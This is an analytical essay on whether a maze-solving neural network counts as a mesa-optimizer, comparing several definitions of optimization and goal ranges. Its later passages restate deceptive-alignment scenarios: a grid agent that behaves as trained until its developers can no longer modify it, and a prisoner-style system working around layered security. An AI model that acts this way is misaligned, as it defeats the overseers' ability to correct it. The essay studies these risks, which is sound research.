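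Ma and Sojoudi first prove that, on densely linked graphs with *N* points, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows at least as fast as *N*², even to name the one point to which a given point leads. They measure a layer's size as the number of attention heads times the width times the numerical precision. Two layers can carry out all of depth-first search with a size of order *N* log *N*. In the construction that proves this, one attention head gives a high score to every unvisited neighbour, and another gives a lower score to the point from which the search arrived, so the transformer backtracks only when no unvisited neighbour remains.

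With three or more layers, a transformer can look ahead and prefer neighbours from which the target is close enough. Its horizon with *k* layers is 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which gives 2 steps for three layers, 5 for five and 17 for seven. Ma and Sojoudi point out that this lookahead does not by itself guarantee short paths or an efficient search in the worst case.

These results concern what a network could do with suitably chosen weights. The proof about training is narrower. It assumes that the first layer and part of the second are fixed in advance, and that the rest is trained on a depth-first search trace from one small graph under every possible relabelling of its points. Under an idealized, continuous form of gradient descent, the error then shrinks towards zero on every graph with the same number of points. An experiment with 16 points, tested on 300 random graphs, matched the predicted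 rates. The training data show each forward and backward move, whereas the maze network saw only finished solutions. The proof therefore shows that training can instil a search procedure that has been demonstrated, but leaves open whether search would arise from rewarding the right answer alone.

Their remark about trees is right about what a tree requires, but it seems too hasty for mazes. Someone who walks from A towards E in the eight-cell maze has to choose between C and F at B. F is a dead end, so choosing it means turning back, and the walk can therefore involve both branching and backtracking even though the maze has only one path. Neither is needed if all the links point away from a root and one works backwards from the target, because each point then has a single predecessor. A maze's links have no such direction. A tree does guarantee that some method without choices exists, and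 dead-end filling is one.

A system can also be searching when the problem is easy. A program that lists all 24 paths from the start and checks where each one ends is plainly searching, even if that is a wasteful way to solve a tree. A tree search that plays tic-tac-toe is still a tree search, although a few simple rules would work as well. The 2019 definition is about the system, so a system can meet it even if the problem doesn't require search.

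The same dispute arose in 2008 in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. One commenter thought the discussion implied that checkers requires no optimization power, because a program could now play it perfectly, as deterministically as water running downhill. Another replied that a known, deterministic solution can still take optimization to produce, and that it would be very odd to call something an optimization problem only until someone solved it.

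The reply correctly shows that the network could be searching even though the maze is a tree, but not that it is. We have to examine the algorithm to find out. The easiness of the problem still matters as evidence, because if a task can be done perfectly without search, doing it perfectly is no particular sign of search.

### Where the objective is, and what the loops imply

The network's supposed goal specifies which two points to join and what counts as joining them. The network certainly has information about the points, because the green and red squares that mark them are in the image it receives again at every step. A representation of what counts as joining them is much harder to find.

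The answer must connect the two marked points and leave out everything unnecessary. The first condition isn't enough, because the untouched maze already connects the points. The rule refers to neither condition. It fills unmarked cells that have at most one open neighbour. A person can prove that this leaves exactly the route when the maze is a tree, but no step of the procedure checks the result. The procedure also has no test for being finished, so whoever runs the network decides how many steps it gets.

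A defender could answer that much ordinary optimization also proceeds without calculating its objective. For example, a program can minimize (x − 3)² by repeatedly replacing x with x − 0.2(x − 3), without ever calculating (x − 3)². The objective is still easy to identify, because the 3 appears in the rule and changing it to a 5 sends x to 5 instead. The marks in the maze serve the same role as the 3.

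The comparison is fair only up to a point. The numerical rule moves x downhill on (x − 3)² from every starting value, so we can reasonably regard it as a way of writing down the objective. Dead-end filling, however, produces a path only when the maze is a tree. When a rule serves an objective only under special conditions, it seems more natural to say that the objective belonged to the training process and that the rule satisfied it under the conditions of training.

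Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence for the defender. When they swapped in features from another maze, the networks recovered, which dead-end filling alone could not do. A system that measures its present state against a goal would be expected to reach the same result from a bad starting point. But a network that kept recomputing each cell from the image and the neighbouring cells could also recover, without measuring how good its current answer was. Much of the question would be settled by finding a quantity in the features that rises as the answer improves, and showing that changing it changes what the network does next. Nobody seems to have reported such a quantity so far.

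When DT-Net leaves a loop in its answer, the answer is not a path, let alone a shortest one, and running the network for more steps doesn't remove the loop. So DT-Net either doesn't have the objective of finding a shortest path, or has that objective but it cannot influence the answer.

They also count against describing dead-end filling as a descent to the smallest connected set. When the eight-cell maze has the extra passage from B to D, filling stops with A, B, C, D and E still open. Removing C would leave four cells that still connect A to E, so a procedure descending towards the smallest connected set would remove it. One could reply that the descent can only remove dead ends and has got stuck. But then the permitted moves explain every answer without the objective.

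Every answer that dead-end filling gives, even in a maze with loops, is the largest set of open cells in which no unmarked cell is a dead end. On a tree, that set is the route. If the branch through G ended in a loop instead of a blind corridor, the loop and the corridor leading to it would stay open, even though no sensible route from A to E goes near the loop. If DT-Net has a mesa-objective, this criterion is a far better candidate than "find the shortest path", and the diagnosis of goal misgeneralization needs something like it. Still, it is little more than a description of the state in which the rule stops making changes. It is a better behavioral objective than the bottle cap's because it is short and predicts the answers to new mazes, but that doesn't show that the network contains it.

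The training data did not determine this criterion either. Knutson and colleagues also trained IT-Net, a network with a different design, only on mazes without loops, and it solved mazes with loops better than DT-Net did. In one of their examples, an IT-Net returned a valid route of length 11 when the shortest had length 8. That answer fits "find some path", but not "find the shortest path" or "remove the dead ends".

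### Which readings let the network in

Whether the maze network is a mesa-optimizer comes down to how one reads two phrases in the definition:

| Phrase | The network qualifies if this means | It does not qualify if this means |
|---|---|---|
| "Searching" | Narrowing down the possible answers, step by step, to the one that remains | Forming candidate routes and testing or scoring them |
| "Explicitly represented" | Holding the particular goal in a form that guides the procedure, so that changing it changes the answer | Holding a criterion and applying it to candidates |

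The network has to satisfy both phrases, so it is a mesa-optimizer only if one reads both generously. Garriga-Alonso roughly does this when he calls it technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points. Under that reading, a trained network that sorted a table by whichever column the input named would also be a mesa-optimizer, because it would narrow down the possible answers and changing the column would change the result.

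The strict readings are closer to the wording of the definition, in which the system looks for elements that "score high" according to the objective function. They also fit better with why Hubinger and colleagues included search in the definition: they expected a searching system to have a coherent objective and to keep pursuing it in unfamiliar situations. On the generous readings, the maze network still has an objective when the maze has loops. But that objective is to remove dead ends, and the network was called an optimizer because it could find a path between any two points.

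## Other criteria for being an optimizer

Whether the maze network is an optimizer under the 2019 definition depends on what counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues chose to define optimizers by search, but other writers use different criteria. Some of these also concern how a system computes its answers. Others concern only what the system does, and the network meets one of them quite easily.

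### Many candidates or a single attempt

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 paper because he thought the word "optimizer" covered two different things. A *selection* process builds a candidate, evaluates it, and tries again, and only its final choice matters. A *control* process gets a single attempt, so every decision along the way counts. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensors but can fly only one course. The 2019 definition includes selection and excludes control, and he wasn't sure this was the right choice.

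A controller need not contain an explicit goal. Demski compares a plant to a very complex thermostat, with no apparent target represented inside it. He places a chess program at the other end of his scale. It plays each game only once but chooses its moves by comparing many possibilities, so it is a controller with a selection process inside. He suspects that systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program's end of the scale.

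He found it hard to distinguish selection from control precisely. Selection processes usually get better feedback than controllers, but gradient descent works with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer still doesn't search. His preferred test was whether only the end result matters or every step does. Natural selection is an exception to this test, because it is clearly selection but acts on organisms as they live. He came to wonder whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

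On Demski's preferred test, the maze network belongs with selection, because a bad picture at step 10 does no harm if the final one is right. But dead-end filling doesn't build and evaluate routes one after another. One could say instead that it selects cells, since Demski's simplest selection process is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, and dead-end filling applies a filter repeatedly. However, he also says that in selection an option's quality doesn't depend on earlier choices. Dead-end filling doesn't meet that condition, because in the eight-cell maze G becomes a dead end only after the procedure has removed H.

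The rule for each cell is more like a thermostat, because it acts on one local reading, the number of open neighbours. The trained network also resembled a controller in that it corrected its answer after Bansal and colleagues moved the end of a maze it had already solved. But the network was correcting its own representation and has no effect on the maze, so it is a controller only if we treat its hidden state as the world it acts on.

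In August 2020, Demski applied the distinction to trained models, using the terms *mesa-search* and *mesa-control*. A mesa-controller steers towards something without searching for the best way to get there. Demski thought that some recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning were a significant counterexample to the idea that mesa-controllers are less worrying than models that plan. These networks keep improving at a new task after their parameters have stopped changing, by storing what they have observed in their activations. Such a network might adapt cleverly to new situations whether or not it searches. A reader asked what capable system would *not* be a mesa-controller, and suggested "competent policy" as a plainer name. The suggestion seems fair for the maze network, since we would expect any network that solves mazes well to notice that the end has moved.

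### Computing each answer afresh

Beren Millidge drew a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation when it arises, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer learns a function from a dataset of problems and solutions, and afterwards just evaluates that function. Training takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over many later uses that each take little. Systems often combine the two, as the Go program AlphaGo does with its trained networks and tree search.

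With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem it is given, while an amortized optimizer would find the best model of the solutions in its dataset. Millidge therefore expects amortized systems to stay closer to their past behaviour.

DT-Net's training is a standard case of amortization, since it learned from mazes and their solutions. But the function it learned is itself a long computation, and in this respect it resembles a direct optimizer. The resemblance ends when a maze has loops. A direct optimizer looking for the shortest path would eventually remove the loops from its answer if it had enough time, while DT-Net leaves them in however long it runs. It computes every answer afresh, but what it computes still depends on what the training solutions happened to have in common.

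Millidge restates the 2019 worry in his own terms, describing a mesa-optimizer as a direct optimizer that arises inside an amortized function because solving the problem directly was the best way to predict the solutions. He tentatively expects a network's architecture to be the main obstacle to this, since direct optimizers typically need many iterations. The maze network can iterate for any number of steps, so this obstacle hardly applies to it.

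A forum user called DragonGod summarized the distinction in 2023, in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, and preferred to treat direct and amortized optimization as ends of a spectrum. A commenter on the post objected that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. This is mostly right, because both choose outputs by how well they serve an objective, and "mesa" adds only that training found the optimizer. Millidge's terms therefore can't settle whether dead-end filling is optimization. They are more useful for the systems that the 2019 definition excludes, because they come with a prediction about how those systems behave on new inputs.

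### Going wrong without searching

Matthew Barnett raised a more practical objection in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), arguing that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing without performing a search. He imagined a network trained to navigate a maze containing chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to get the reward. The network could do well by following a wall until it sees a key and then moving towards it. If keys later stopped being useful, it would presumably keep collecting them. That would be an inner alignment failure, even though the network is only applying a rule of thumb.

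Barnett also thought that humans fail the definition, which is awkward for the definition because humans were supposed to be the prototypical mesa-optimizers. Most human behaviour is habitual, and he doubted that people usually consider more than three or four options before acting. Commenters replied that people do sometimes search explicitly, for instance when trying to get out of debt.

A system could be dangerous in the way the 2019 paper describes even if it optimizes explicitly only some of the time and this explains very little of its behaviour. One commenter illustrated this with a prison that has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. A prisoner who would leave only if she happened to find the doors open has a 0.1⁵ chance of getting through all five layers, or 1 in 100,000. Another prisoner lives in much the same way but spends an hour a day working on his escape. He may find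 a way to make all five layers fail at once, so the 1 in 100,000 estimate doesn't apply to him.

Barnett preferred the term *malign generalization*, which he took from Hjalmar Wijk. It happens when a system behaves so badly in deployment that people would rather it had failed completely. When asked for a realistic example that didn't involve a mesa-optimizer, he didn't yet have one. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors agreed in the discussion that "mesa-optimizer" assumes too much, but thought it would go too far to give up all talk of goals. The co-author most wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goal can differ from the criterion training used to select it. That could be true whether or not the system searches.

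DT-Net's competent mistakes on loops fit Barnett's description well, except that the result isn't malign. An output that includes a loop still eliminates many wrong turnings, so it is better than no answer. We can also apply Barnett's description without deciding whether removing dead ends was the network's goal.

### Recovering from interference

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances. This definition doesn't refer to goals or search.

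Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result. Flint says the first guess can be any number, but a negative guess can lead to −√2, and the program stops immediately at 0 because the slope there is zero. He does accept, though, that every optimizing system reaches its target from only a limited range of starting points.

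A ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system on this definition, though not a very robust one. A tree is also one, since it keeps growing after it loses a branch. Moving billiard balls are not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap isn't either, because water that gets outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint excludes a network that identifies faces in a single pass through its layers. The maze network updates a state over many steps, so we can ask where that state ends up and whether it still gets there after a disturbance.

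Dead-end filling recovers from some disturbances. Suppose it starts on an acyclic maze with an arbitrary pattern of open and filled cells. If the whole route is open, the procedure fills any other open cells and gives the right answer. If a cell on the route is filled, the procedure can't reopen it. The route cells on either side then become dead ends and are filled one after another, until only the start and end are open.

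When the procedure joins A and E in the eight-cell maze, the six unmarked cells have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. The eight patterns in which B, C and D are all open lead to the route, and the other 56 leave only A and E. If the route had ten unmarked cells, only one pattern in 1,024 would work. Dead-end filling is therefore an optimizing system, but its basin becomes a smaller share of the possible patterns as routes get longer.

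The trained network is more robust, since it recovered when Bansal and colleagues swapped in features from another maze. Their experiment is very close to Flint's test of overwriting a variable. DT-Net's features often end up alternating between two states, but this doesn't matter because a set of targets can include a repeating cycle.

However, a local rule could also recover without comparing its answer with a goal. Suppose each cell keeps a note for each of its openings, recording whether the start or end lies somewhere beyond it. The note is "yes" if the neighbour on that side is marked, or if any of the neighbour's notes about its *other* openings is "yes". An unmarked cell is on the route if at least two of its notes are "yes".

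Suppose someone replaces every note with nonsense. A note about an opening into a dead end is correct again after one round, because it depends only on whether that cell is marked in the image. Each later round corrects the notes one cell further back, so in the eight-cell maze they are all correct after four rounds. The rule never compares routes or scores its answer, and with the extra passage from B to D it makes the same mistake as dead-end filling. No one has shown that DT-Net works like this, but such a rule would explain both its recovery and its errors on loops.

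More precise interference could help to tell these possibilities apart. A researcher would first have to learn how the network's features represent a closed cell, and then write that into C while the network is joining A and E:

| What the researcher does | Dead-end filling | The rule with notes | A network that prefers shorter routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes C in the maze without loops | Only A and E remain | The full route returns | The full route returns |
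| Adds the passage from B to D, lets the network finish, then closes C | A–B–D–E remains | The loop returns | A–B–D–E remains |

In the second test, closing C gives the network the shortest route. If the network then put C back, it would return to a longer route, which would be hard to reconcile with any preference for short routes.

The network seems to satisfy Flint's definition fairly well, but so does the sorting routine, which still puts the items in the same final order if someone scrambles the list halfway through. Breadth-first search does much worse, because falsely marking a cell as visited may permanently prevent it from finding the route. Flint's test therefore almost reverses the judgement that breadth-first search is a search and sorting is not. *Defining optimization* makes the related complaint that most definitions count any system with an attractor, however simple, although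 people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Flint would presumably reply that optimization comes in degrees, and that a ball in a valley does very little of it.

### Which description predicts better

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also judge a system by its behaviour, but they ask how an observer can best predict it. They call a system a *device* if the best description says directly how it responds to inputs, and an *agent* if the best description gives a goal that it pursues. They start by treating the two as equally likely and then apply Bayes' rule:

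P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the goal-based descriptions, taken over all the goals under consideration. M_device is the corresponding average over the mechanical descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Either the triangle was a device that could react only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, or it was an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it followed the walls, it was almost certainly a device, even though someone might say it wanted to avoid walls.

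The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Orseau and colleagues scored how badly each description predicted these movements, so lower scores are better. A device scored 64.5, an agent with a fixed goal 92.1, and an agent that could switch goals 30.3. The triangle therefore looked like a device until they included agents that could switch goals.

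They put thermostats on the "knife edge" between the two, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The maze network seems to be in the same position on mazes without loops, where "it fills dead ends" and "it draws the path between the marks" are both short and predict the same pictures. The network's ability to join any two points isn't evidence for one description over the other, because both cover every pair.

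Mazes with loops break the tie between describing DT-Net as a device that fills dead ends and describing it as having the goal of drawing the shortest path. Suppose we allow each description to be wrong 1% of the time. Each time DT-Net keeps a loop in its output, as dead-end filling predicts, the odds shift by at least 99 to 1 against the shortest-path goal, so the device description soon looks more likely. But we could propose a different goal, such as keeping the largest set of open cells that has no unmarked dead ends. This goal predicts the same pictures as dead-end filling, so the tie returns, apart from any penalty for considering such an odd goal.

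The method also gives a very different result from the 2019 definition for some powerful systems. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even without the tree search, and its moves are much easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its weights. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and assumptions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that they tested their method only in small gridworlds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) doubts that one can, even in principle, separate agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. There are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, as the odd goal for the maze network suggests.

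### The case for a narrow definition

The main reason to keep the 2019 definition is that it supports arguments about a model's internal mechanism. If a model contains a search and an objective, researchers may be able to separate them and examine the objective before the model does anything harmful. One reply to Barnett made roughly this point, and he answered that a technique for extracting an explicit objective won't find one if the network doesn't have one. Both points seem right, so researchers have good reason to find out which kind of model they have.

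The distinction also affects what kind of danger to expect. A model that explicitly plans might work out that it should behave well until its developers can no longer stop it. Demski thinks a controller could also be severely misaligned, but not through such a plan. If "mesa-optimizer" covered thermostats and sorting routines, arguments about planning would no longer apply to mesa-optimizers in general.

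The maze network also shows why mechanisms are worth studying, since anyone who knew that it filled dead ends could have predicted its mistakes on loops. But it doesn't show that search is the only mechanism worth worrying about. It seems best to keep "mesa-optimizer" for systems that search, as long as nobody assumes that all other systems are safe.

| Criterion | What it tests | Verdict on the maze network | Does the range of goals matter? |
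|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 definition | Whether the system searches using an explicit objective | Only on generous readings | No |
| Selection | Whether it tries candidates and compares them | No, unless filtering cells is enough | No |
| Control | Whether it steers a single attempt using feedback | Only if its hidden state counts as the world | No |
| Direct optimization | Whether it optimizes afresh for each input | It computes afresh, but does not optimize for the shortest path | No |
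| Malign generalization | Whether it does something worse than failing in new situations | No, though it does misgeneralize | No |
| Optimizing system | Whether it reaches a small target set despite disturbance | Yes | Not in the definition, though Flint separately measures how easily a system's target can change |
| Agent or device | Whether a goal or a mechanism predicts it better | Device, unless the observer adds a goal that matches the mechanism | Yes, through the goals the observer considers |

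## What it means for a system to have a range of goals

Garriga-Alonso complained that the maze network can optimize for only a very limited range of goals. A "range of goals" could mean the variety of situations in which a system pursues one goal, the goals a user can give it, or the goals its machinery could serve if someone changed its internal state. A system can have a wide range in one of these senses and almost none in the others.

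### Situations, inputs and edits

An agent that always goes to red things has one goal, but it may pursue that goal in millions of different mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with another object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, half of which had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training.

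Each of these agents had trained with only one object in the maze at a time, so it had never been taught to choose between two. Even so, a single score for each object predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing. Each agent therefore seems to have something close to one fixed ranking of objects, which it applies in every maze. Features of the first object often kept some of their value after the second stage, so the ranking didn't reflect only the agent's latest task. These agents act coherently in a wide range of situations, but a user can't instruct them to fetch a particular object.

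A user can tell the maze network which points to join, by choosing where to put the green and red squares. We can write this as

output = f(s, g)

where *s* is the situation, *g* is the goal, and *f* is the trained system with its parameters fixed. For the maze network, *s* is the arrangement of walls, *g* is the pair of marked cells, and the output is a picture of the route. The system's *goal family* is the set of goals that can go in the place of *g*. Brown and Young's agents have no *g*, only f(s).

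Testing whether a system uses *g* requires changing the goal while keeping the situation the same, because a system can perform well without using *g*. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) worked with π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. On one set of ten simulated tasks, it succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with no instruction. Anyone who saw only its success rate with instructions might credit it with ten goals, when it could often infer the task from the scene.

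A system may also have machinery that could pursue goals nobody can set through its input. Suppose the red-seeking agent stores the colour it is looking for somewhere in its activations. A researcher who found where might overwrite "red" with "blue" and make the same agent seek blue things. Its goal family would contain one goal in ordinary use but several if its activations were edited.

### Why counting goals misleads

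The number of goals in a family is a poor measure of its range. A 25-cell maze has 25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300 pairs of cells, and a 2,500-cell maze has 3,123,750. DT-Net handles both sizes with the same parameters, so by that count its range of goals grows about ten-thousandfold when someone gives it the larger maze. But every one of these goals has the form "join __ and __", and the larger maze only adds more ways to fill in the two blanks.

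A system might also accept "join __ and __ while avoiding __". In a 25-cell maze, the third blank has 23 possible values, which makes 6,900 goals. This is far fewer than 3,123,750, even though the system has the new ability to avoid a chosen cell.

Dead-end filling can also connect more than two points. It never fills a marked cell, so on a tree it stops only when every remaining dead end is marked. The remaining cells are then the smallest connected piece of the maze that contains all the marks. A 25-cell maze has 2²⁵ − 25 − 1 = 33,554,406 sets of two or more cells to mark, and the same rules work for all of them.

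For example, suppose someone marks A, E and H in the eight-cell maze, where A to E form a row, F connects to B, and a branch runs from C through G to H. F is the only unmarked dead end, so the procedure fills it. B still opens onto A and C, and G onto C and H, so there is nothing else to fill. The answer is the row from A to E plus the branch to H.

Even in this small maze, the number of goals depends on how one counts them. There are 247 sets of two or more cells to mark, but dead-end filling gives only 49 different answers. For example, marking A, C and E gives the same answer as marking A and E, because C is already on the route. The answers would differ in a maze where C was off the route, so "join A and E" and "join A, C and E" could be counted as one goal or two.

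These results are about the algorithm, and nobody seems to have tested whether the trained network would join three points. Its training images had one green square and one red square, and the correct route never branched, so it might ignore a third mark or draw a meaningless path around it. A, E and H would be a fair first test, since all three are dead ends and the network has trouble with starts that have several openings.

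That trouble also makes the network's goal family narrower than "any two points", at least if we include only goals it achieves reliably. The eight-cell maze has 28 pairs of cells. In 22 of them, at least one cell is a dead end and could serve as the start. The other six pair up B, C, D and G, which all have more than one opening, and DT-Net might well fail on some of those pairs.

There are also many goals that marks can't express. A user can't ask for a route that avoids a certain cell, is shorter than the alternatives, visits places in a given order, or leads to the nearer of two exits. The first two hardly matter on a tree, because the only route is also the shortest, and avoiding a cell is either impossible or makes no difference. They matter more when the maze has loops, but dead-end filling then stops giving proper routes.

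The user can get around some of these limits by expressing part of the goal in *s* instead of *g*. Suppose the maze has the extra passage from B to D, and the user wants to get from A to E without passing through C. No mark means "avoid", but the user can draw a wall over C. The procedure then fills F, G and H and leaves A–B–D–E, which is the correct route.

It seems reasonable to say that walling off cells widens the goal family to include avoiding a particular cell, because the user only has to know which cell to avoid. A user who wanted the cheapest route could also wall off everything else, but would have to find that route first. A goal shouldn't count as part of a system's range if the user has to work out the answer before stating the goal.

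### One fixed goal, or a new goal for each maze

Under a generous reading of the 2019 definition, the maze network has a mesa-objective. Is that objective the same every time, or does each pair of marks give the network a new one?

The case for a single mesa-objective is that nothing in the network's parameters changes between mazes. Its objective would be "join whatever is marked", and the marks would just be information about the current maze. Hubinger and colleagues take a similar view when they say that a mesa-optimizer's objective depends entirely on its internal workings. They summarize the relation between the two objectives as

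θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π for a policy, a rule that gives an output for every input. The base optimizer picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. The mesa-optimizer's policy is the one that does best on the mesa-optimizer's own objective, O_mesa. Once training has fixed θ, there is only one O_mesa.

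The argument for counting many mesa-objectives is that a mesa-objective is supposed to be the criterion for choosing among outputs, and that criterion changes with the marked cells. The picture of F–B–C–G–H is a bad output when A and E are marked and a perfect one when F and H are. We can predict what the network will do with this maze from the goal "join A and E", but not from "join whatever is marked". Treating "join whatever is marked" as the network's one fixed goal would also imply that every perfectly obedient system has the same goal, "do what the instruction says", however different the instructions were.

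We can treat O(s, g, y), the score of output *y*, as one function with *g* among its inputs, or as a separate function of *s* and *y* for each *g*. The two readings are mathematically equivalent, but they suggest different places to look for a mismatch with the base objective.

On the fixed reading, the mismatch is in the general rule, so DT-Net's mistake on loops can appear with any pair of marks.

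If each input creates a new goal, the network could get some goals right and others wrong. For example, suppose the requested object was always the nearest one during a robot's training. The robot might treat every request as "fetch the nearest object", or it might learn what "cup" means but not "bowl". The user supplies part of the goal, so training can go wrong in how the robot translates the request into its own criterion. Tests that cover only a few goals can easily miss this mismatch.

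Hubinger and colleagues discuss something similar when they distinguish two ways for a model to end up aligned with the base objective. Training may build the base objective into the mesa-objective, or the model may learn about the base objective from its input and have a mesa-objective that "points to" what it has learned. They call the second *corrigible alignment*, and suggest that information from the input may be represented less stably. The maze network's marks aren't quite like this, because they specify the points but not what counts as joining them, so a network could follow the marks faithfully and still have the wrong objective.

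It seems clearest to use "mesa-objective" for the fixed rule and "goals" for the things that vary from input to input. The mesa-objective can then be wrong even when the system has a very wide range of goals.

It can also be wrong when there is no goal family, because one fixed objective is enough to meet the 2019 definition. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their most worrying case with an agent on a 3×3 grid that has a single objective. Training rewards it for reaching the top-left corner, but its own objective is to reach the top-right corner as often as possible over five runs. The developers will modify it only after the first two runs, and only if it goes the wrong way. If it goes to the top-right corner immediately, they change its objective, so it gets there only once. If it behaves as they want in the first two runs, it can go to the top-right corner in the other three.

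This agent must have knowledge of its situation and an objective that covers several runs, but it does not need a range of goals. The maze network accepts hundreds or millions of goals but has nothing like that knowledge.

### General-purpose search

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, makes replaceable goals much more central. He defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. The process needn't produce complete plans and then compare them. Someone planning a trip to the shops might find a free hour, then choose a shop near where she will be, and leave the exact route until later. This rules out an enormous number of plans without her having to consider each one.

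Dead-end filling also rules out routes without representing them, so Wentworth's account fits it better than a strict reading of the 2019 definition does. One of his examples of a search with replaceable goals is a path-finding algorithm that accepts any start and end point in a graph, which is nearly the same range of goals that Garriga-Alonso considered too limited. Wentworth doesn't say how broad a class of goals has to be, but for general-purpose search he clearly has in mind a much broader class than pairs of points, since he is trying to explain how people can do so many different jobs.

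Wentworth expects searches to have replaceable goals partly because such goals are useful for solving subproblems. A search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can call itself to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, but only if its endpoints are replaceable. Dead-end filling doesn't create subproblems. It accepts different endpoints because the training mazes had different endpoints, so its success with them isn't evidence for this part of Wentworth's argument.

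In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes a way to use such a search and calls the proposal "Just Retarget the Search". Developers would look inside an AI for its concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions. They would then find its search process and replace that process's goal with the concept. This assumes that the AI has a suitable concept in a form they can recognize, and that training has produced a search with a replaceable goal.

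If it worked, the developers would be setting the mesa-objective directly, so there would be no inner alignment problem, though they would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth doubts the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous. He also expects developers would have to repeat the procedure during training, while the search was still forming, so that the AI didn't become dangerous before they applied it.

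One objection in the comments is that the best searches depend on shortcuts that suit a single goal. The chess program Stockfish has a lot of machinery for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone asked it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, that machinery would help little, and its stored endgame results would be worthless. A retargeted system might therefore pursue its new goal quite badly.

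Wentworth answered a similar objection by arguing that shortcuts often depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, it helps to prefer squares closer to the destination in a straight line, whatever the destination is. Dead-end filling supports his view to some extent, because a blind corridor is useless to anyone travelling between two points outside it. But someone who wants to visit every cell has to enter the blind corridors. Whether a shortcut still works when the goal changes depends on how different the new goal is, so both sides seem partly right.

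In another exchange, a commenter described two kinds of system that Wentworth might have been imagining. The whole AI might be a search for one goal, in which case training would presumably fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Or the AI might contain a search subroutine to which another part of the system kept sending new problems. The commenter hadn't thought that this second kind of AI was a mesa-optimizer, and asked "what would its mesa objective be?" Wentworth, who meant roughly the second kind, replied that developers should replace the goal only in the "outermost call", the problem that all the others help solve, and leave the search free to set its own subproblems.

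A search subroutine might accept almost any goal without having one of its own, whereas the agent on the 3×3 grid has a single goal that can't be swapped for another. We can say that an AI with a search subroutine has a mesa-objective if the outermost call to the subroutine uses a stable goal. But we can't tell whether it does from the range of goals the subroutine accepts.

### Changing a maze agent's target from the inside

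Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to redirect a trained network by editing its activations. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train the network to move an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and chooses one move at a time, whereas DT-Net draws a whole route. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

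Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between these two destinations. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and predicting from three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The distances were the straight line from the corner to the cheese, the straight line from the point where the paths divide to the cheese, and the number of steps from that point to the cheese. The agent therefore seems to have at least two goals, and the maze affects which one it pursues.

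The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them tracked the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the cheese's position, although the 11% suggests that they also carry some other information.

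In one edit, Mini and colleagues changed only one of 32,768 activations. They set one position in a cheese-tracking channel to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. If p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of the right moves along the direct path to a square, their measure is

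P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

which is a kind of average probability per move. On 13×13 mazes it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These numbers sound higher than they are. An agent with a 0.647 chance of making each right move would complete a ten-move path without a single deviation only 1.3% of the time, and 0.695 raises this to 2.6%. (It could still arrive after a wrong move.) Squares far from the usual path to the top-right corner were harder to target.

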